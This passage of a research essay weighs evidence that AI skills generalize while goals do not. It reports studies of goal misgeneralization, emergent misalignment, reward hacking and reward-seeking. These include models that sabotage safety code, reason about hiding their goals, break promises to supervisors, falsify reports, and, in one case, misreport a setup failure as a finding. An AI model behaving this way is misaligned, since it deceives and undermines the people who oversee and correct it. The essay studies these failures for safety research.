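where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate values for two subjects:

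| | Overall | Math | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

OpenAI's model led in math and Anthropic's led in software, but the gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A single dimension therefore separates older models from newer ones well, but is much less good at ranking leading models released around the same time.

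### What else could make scores rise together

Epoch's 2025 post describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

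A made-up example shows how little the correlations can reveal. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, with these scores:

| Model | Math | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| 2025 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 2026 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

The developer achieved each gain by adding math problems, code or court documents, and each kind of material helped only with its own subject. The correlations are still perfect, and one component captures all the variation, because the developer's growing budget raised all three scores. A larger network trained on more of everything would produce the same table, even if it were mostly storing more of the shallow patterns that Yudkowsky and Soares suspected in the models of 2024.

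The age of the models makes this worse. As Epoch AI points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task. Suppose a score is the sum of a general level, which is the same on both of two benchmarks, and a part specific to each benchmark. If the general level has standard deviation σ_g and each specific part has σ_s, the correlation between the benchmarks is

σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_s²)

Across models released over several years, σ_g might be 20 points and σ_s 8, which gives a correlation of 0.86. Among models released in the same few months, σ_g might be only 4, and the correlation falls to 0.2 even though the specific skills vary just as much. The formula is the same whether the general level is a reasoning skill or just the amount of money spent on training.

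The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. It argues that the index measures a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it. That seems right, and it applies to any factor that researchers extract from test scores.

The post's author considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math without further investment. The author sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training tasks for particular industries. But developers might spend this way even if each task also helped with others. The author would like to test whether models' scores on an unusual task still follow the general factor, but outsiders can't tell which tasks would be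 unusual because they don't know what the models trained on.

### Training on math and testing elsewhere

A more direct approach is to train a model in one subject and see how its other abilities change. Math is a popular choice because computers can mark the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) took more than 20 models that did very well on recent math benchmarks and tested them on other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science questions and planning, and on tasks that need less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The gains in math carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others.

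Those models differed in many ways besides their math training, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison using math data alone. They trained one version of the model by imitation, having it reproduce worked solutions word by word, and another by reinforcement, having it write its own solutions and rewarding it when the answer was right. Reinforcement generalized well to other subjects, while imitation often made the model lose general abilities it already had.

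This is better evidence for a shared core than any correlation, because growing budgets and newer models can't explain it. It also helps the defenders in practice, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement. But the contrast between reinforcement and imitation has two possible causes. Practice at math may strengthen habits that help everywhere, such as checking each step, or reinforcement may disturb the network less, so that it forgets less of what it had learned. Only the habits would be the kind of core Soares described. The researchers found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and outputs much more than reinforcement did, so forgetting probably accounts for part of the difference.

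The models had also already been trained on a vast amount of text about many subjects. Math training may have taught them to make better use of skills they had learned from that text. Those skills could still be general, but they would come more from the breadth of the earlier training than from math.

### A counterexample no one had found

Generalization includes both transfer between subjects and solving previously unsolved problems in a familiar subject. The evidence from 2026 for the second kind is very strong.

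Mathematicians call a line or plane an invariant subspace if an operation maps it into itself, as turning a globe does with its axis. The invariant subspace problem concerns operations on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The operations must respect addition and scaling, and must not stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operation leaves some closed subspace invariant, other than the zero point and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operations that leave no such subspace invariant, but only in spaces that have lengths without angles.

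On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert space, found by an internal Claude model. The company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a proof assistant. Go Check Yourself rebuilt that version and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The group also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space, not one of the easier cases.

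Two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, had claimed the opposite answer. So the model had no published counterexample to copy, and some of the literature would have misled it. A computer can check the proof, so readers don't have to worry that it only looks convincing, as they would with an essay or a business plan.

This refutes the idea that trained networks can only repeat or lightly rearrange known answers. It is weaker evidence for a core of ability that serves different subjects. The same checking that makes the proof trustworthy also lets developers reward correct proofs in enormous numbers, so one would expect specialized training to work best in math. As Epoch notes in its post, AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else. Claude models are obviously much broader than that, but proving a great theorem doesn't show it.

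### Two tied models at work

Epoch has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round, in which six models were given 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a model's score was the share it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each, which fits their similar places on the index.

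The next pair of models did not fit so well. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). But when Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) graded them on Epoch's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

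If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about eight points on the index between them but did no better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's gained about ten and did much better. With so few tasks, luck on a couple of them could explain some of the gap, and Epoch's work is only one kind of work. Still, a single ability that determines all performance would not easily explain the difference. The results fit better with the view that models share some general skill and also have specialized skills that benchmarks measure unevenly. Hong and colleagues attribute the unevenness partly to benchmarks favoring tasks that are easy to grade and to developers sometimes training for the benchmarks.

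The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In the November round, models often kept their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important results and preferred their own output to better human work.

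### The reading the defense needs

The 2022 argument depends on something like the deep world, where a good part of what benchmarks measure is skill that a network can apply in fields it wasn't trained in. That skill could come from a collection of reusable habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and noticing contradictions, and doesn't require a single circuit that does all the reasoning.

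AI could still become extremely capable in the contingent world. Epoch's author expects developers to keep raising scores on all the benchmarks for as long as they can pay for the data and computing power. But each ability would arrive because someone had trained it, and developers could examine the system's behavior in that field during training. Such AI would be dangerous in some fields, and its goals might still be wrong, but it would lack the imbalance that Soares predicted.

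The math experiment suggests that some skill is shared, and the gap on Epoch's tasks shows that much is not. The general factor is compatible with almost any mixture of shared and separate skills, so it neither proves a core nor rules one out. None of these tests addresses the other half of the premise, that the shared skills would serve one goal as well as another, because benchmarks measure whether a model succeeded at the task it was given.

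Byrnes's version doesn't require a single factor behind all abilities, but it needs an AI with discernment outside math as well. A model that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery doesn't yet have enough discernment to run a long research programme alone.

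## Evidence that trained networks learn proxies as goals

A sharp left turn requires a network's skills to carry over to new situations while its goals don't. Since 2021, researchers have looked for this combination by training networks with gradient descent and then changing the networks' surroundings or beliefs. In all of these experiments, gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, with no genome in between, so a genomic bottleneck can't explain the failures.

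The best evidence for the 2022 argument would be a network that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal despite a correct training signal, and keeps pursuing it after further training. Each of the main experiments has some of these features, but none clearly has them all.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the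 coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting the misses takes some care because the coin often lies on the agent's way, so the agent can get it without seeking it. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got a randomly placed coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever with the coin just to its left.

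CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill and its training reward was correct, with every point coming from a coin. But "move right" is only a rough description of what the agent learned. It had two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the same rewards taught them different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

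The critic's failure is some evidence against Millidge's view that judging generalizes better than doing, but he had in mind judges built on large language models, and this critic was trained only on the game. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help always improved results, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not have had the coin as a goal, just as our ancestors could not have had genetic fitness as a goal. Pope's point about concepts therefore limits what we can infer about language models from CoinRun.

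Another of Langosco's tests is closer to the human case. The agent used keys to open chests in a maze, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys displayed in its inventory.

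Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies to people's interest in food and love. People get feedback every day on how well they eat, but they wait years for descendants. The researchers cite earlier findings that learners with limited experience or computing power often do better at the real goal when they train on a proxy. This is a good reason to expect proxies under gradient descent too, though the experiment doesn't establish that the agent hoarded keys for this reason.

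Better data largely fixed the CoinRun problem. Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of their training levels. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. As with the red lettuce in the two-weight model, a few cases in which the goal and the proxy earn different rewards can be enough to fix the problem.

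But designers have to vary the feature that could serve as a proxy. The original levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. A similar agent, trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, kept using location as a proxy until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. The CoinRun researchers also trained new agents on the improved levels instead of correcting old ones, so their result shows that varied data can prevent a wrong goal, but not how easily it can remove one.

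### Bad code and a bad character

Language models already have concepts of honesty and harm when developers start to shape their conduct. Pope expected these concepts to help, but in 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that they can also spread bad behavior. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples, all programming tasks, in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the model answered a selected set of open-ended questions in harmful or hostile ways about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

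The researchers also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Writing the code no longer betrayed the user, so what the models learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's character.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then asked why the model didn't simply learn to write bad code. Their paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 post, describes models trained on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning made them misaligned in general. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty:

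loss = error on the medical examples + β · D

Here D measures how far the model's probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Training with this penalty found the narrow solution. But the broad solution fit the medical examples better for a weight change of the same size, and its fit worsened less when the researchers perturbed the weights.

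Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also report that misalignment varied across questions. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that much of this pattern existed before fine-tuning.

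This complicates Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a huge network, unlike a small genome, will store many exceptions to a simple rule. Here, a huge network had the capacity to learn "be harmful only about medicine" but learned something broader. Fine-tuning is short and often trains only a small set of added weights, which may itself favor broad solutions. Still, removing the genomic bottleneck doesn't make a network learn everything as separate rules and exceptions.

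Emergent misalignment is also weaker evidence for the 2022 argument because the training signal itself was at fault. The model kept its skill, but the researchers had presented insecure code and bad advice as the right answers. In CoinRun, by contrast, training never rewarded the agent for ignoring a coin. The emergent misalignment experiments show how widely the effects of bad training can spread, but the 2022 argument requires an explanation of how a model can learn a bad goal from good training.

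Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. With the lengths evened out and the meaning unchanged, fine-tuning could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. A quick recovery on a standard set of questions is therefore poor evidence that a model's motives have changed.

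If a bad disposition can spread from one subject to others, a good one may too. OpenAI tested this with realistic conversations on subjects such as health, law and science, designed to train traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. It trained one model on these conversations with reinforcement learning and compared it with another trained with the same computing power but without them. The first model did better on more than 80 percent of over 50 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behavior.

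Soares believed that skills have an attractor well and that goals have none. These results suggest that a language model has several attractor wells for its conduct, probably acquired from human writing, and that a little training can move it into a good or a bad one. This is more encouraging than his 2022 argument implied. But the tests mostly use situations that people already know how to describe and grade, so they can't show whether a good disposition would last through a self-generated distribution shift.

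### When tests reward cheating

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. A coding model might pass a test by fixing the program or by tampering with the test, and a grader that checks only whether the test passes will reward both equally. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade their own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

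*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with a code that signals success.

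As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses, though they hadn't trained it to do either of these things.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on ordinary conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This result resembles OpenMind's false reassurance in Soares's story, except that the researchers knew which flaw in the rewards had caused the misalignment.

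Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in these tasks. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the computer security class, this is probably because training a model to cheat with permission does less to turn it into the kind of character that cheats people.

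Developers can use a monitor to detect cheats and penalize them, but the model may then learn cheats that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when the monitor detects a cheat, developers train only a separate set of weights on that attempt, then delete those weights after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could remove even cheats that the monitors hadn't caught, and the models still learned the task.

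Developers who set the weights directly can choose where a lesson is stored, whereas natural selection couldn't confine a bad habit to one removable part of the brain. The remedy therefore supports Pope's view that training and natural selection offer very different kinds of control, although nobody has yet shown that it works on the largest models.

### Models that follow the grader

A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping the hardest test, or because it cares about its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the second tendency, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It may value the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else,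 such as avoiding changes to its goals, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two.

A model that seeks reward and a model whose goal is to help behave identically in training whenever the grader rewards help. The same problem arises in Hubinger and colleagues' button and lamp example, where unplugging the lamp would distinguish the two systems. To distinguish reward-seeking models from helpful ones, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader.

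Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers chose styles that were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, then measured how often each copy used a given style in new programs. The documents had to give users a different preference from the grader's because a helpful model trained only on the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

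If R₁ is how often a model uses the style when it believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often when it believes the grader prefers the opposite, then the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive Δ means the model's behavior favors the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure from compressing differences when a model uses a style almost always or almost never.

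The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

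The team then did the same with honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
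|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made the model keep its word. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that the model was honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

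The method also worked fairly well on models whose preferences the researchers already knew. It usually identified whether they had trained a model to please the grader, the users or the leadership, though it struggled with the model trained to please users. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat. That model's average shift toward the grader on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same training increased Kimi K2.5's shift only from 2 to 15 points.

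Other evidence also suggests that trained networks learn proxies as goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's own summary, describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Anthropic's monitors found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

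However, the effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the growth in o3 may depend on the model's size, the amount of reinforcement or the tasks, and one run at one company can't establish how common the effect is.

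Reward-seeking doesn't quite fit either side's predictions. Yudkowsky and Pope agreed that training a system on a measure almost never makes it want that measure. The human equivalent of reward-seeking would be consulting a geneticist before deciding whether to keep a promise, to find out which choice would pass on more genes. A language model can do something similar because it can have a concept of its grader. Pope was right that a network can learn to care about a concept it already has, but that concept could be the grader instead of the intended goal.

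The late checkpoint clearly kept its skill, since it broke its promises in order to finish the work. Faulty rewards may have encouraged it to follow the grader, but Højmark and colleagues argue that even a perfect grader would not fix the problem. A model that follows such a grader does well until nobody is grading, and then nothing ensures that it does what its developers want. Of the three kinds of experiment, this one comes closest to providing the evidence needed to support the 2022 argument.

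It is unclear whether further training can remove reward-seeking. Training against a reward-seeker's bad behavior may teach it only that the grader now penalizes that behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when models were more aware of their graders, and evidence that inoculation prompting only partly prevents bad generalization. But they measured reward-seeking without trying to remove it. Their o3 checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave.

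### Which traits spread in training

Because reinforcement makes successful answers more likely, any trait that tends to accompany success will spread, even if it contributes nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the spread of traits in a population. In its simplest form, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

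Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, z̄ is the share of answers that have the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if w is higher on average for answers with the trait than for those without it.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers mention the grader. Of these, 60 percent pass the test, compared with 50 percent of the rest, perhaps because longer answers are more careful and more likely to mention grading. If each round of training multiplies the probability of a passing answer by 1.1 before rescaling, the covariance is 0.0016 and w̄ is 1.052. The share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20 percent to about 20.15 percent. That change is hardly noticeable, but the share would reach 97 percent if the pass rates stayed the same for 500 rounds.

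Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked the traits of real language models in training. Pope's objection that a genome only builds a learner doesn't apply here, because z describes the model's own answers. But the equation is a method of accounting, so researchers still have to find out which traits correlate with reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 3, 2026) takes up that problem. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several training setups. The framework predicts that if computing power stays fixed, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model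 in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has 400 rounds of training, divided equally among its environments, and each environment has its own trick for scoring well. The odds of the model using a trick instead of failing start at 1 to 100, and each round in that trick's environment multiplies them by 1.1. The odds of reward-seeking start at 1 to 1 million. Because reward-seeking helps less than a trick, each round multiplies its odds by only 1.05, but rounds in every environment raise them.

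| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final odds of each local trick | Final odds of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1.9 million to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 138 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 to 15 | 300 to 1 |

In this calculation, a model trained in two environments learns the tricks, while a model trained in 20 gets too little practice at any one trick and learns to seek reward instead. The calculation leaves out a good deal, including the fact that reinforcement weakens once a model succeeds nearly every time, so a model with plenty of practice in each environment might learn the local tricks first.

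Variety had a different effect in CoinRun, where varied levels corrected the goal because running right no longer earned full reward once the coin moved. No new environment can penalize reward-seeking in this way, because the model will look for whatever earns reward there too. More variety may therefore remove proxies tied to particular features, such as the right-hand wall, while strengthening reward-seeking, which is rewarded in every environment.

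Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work everywhere, including arithmetic and trying to do what the developers want. In the calculation, if a helpful motive earned as much as reward-seeking, its odds would also grow by a factor of 1.05 each round. If it started out 100 times as common, it would stay that way. But suppose the graders occasionally make mistakes that a model with the helpful motive doesn't exploit, so the odds of that motive grow by a factor of only 1.049. Reward-seeking would then catch up after about 4,800 rounds.

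Developers might therefore raise the starting odds of the helpful motive by training on good traits before heavy reinforcement, and they can narrow the difference in growth with more accurate graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favors, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. It suggests that inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to exploit a faulty test, could help aligned motives compete, since the model can then earn the full reward without going against its developers' wishes.
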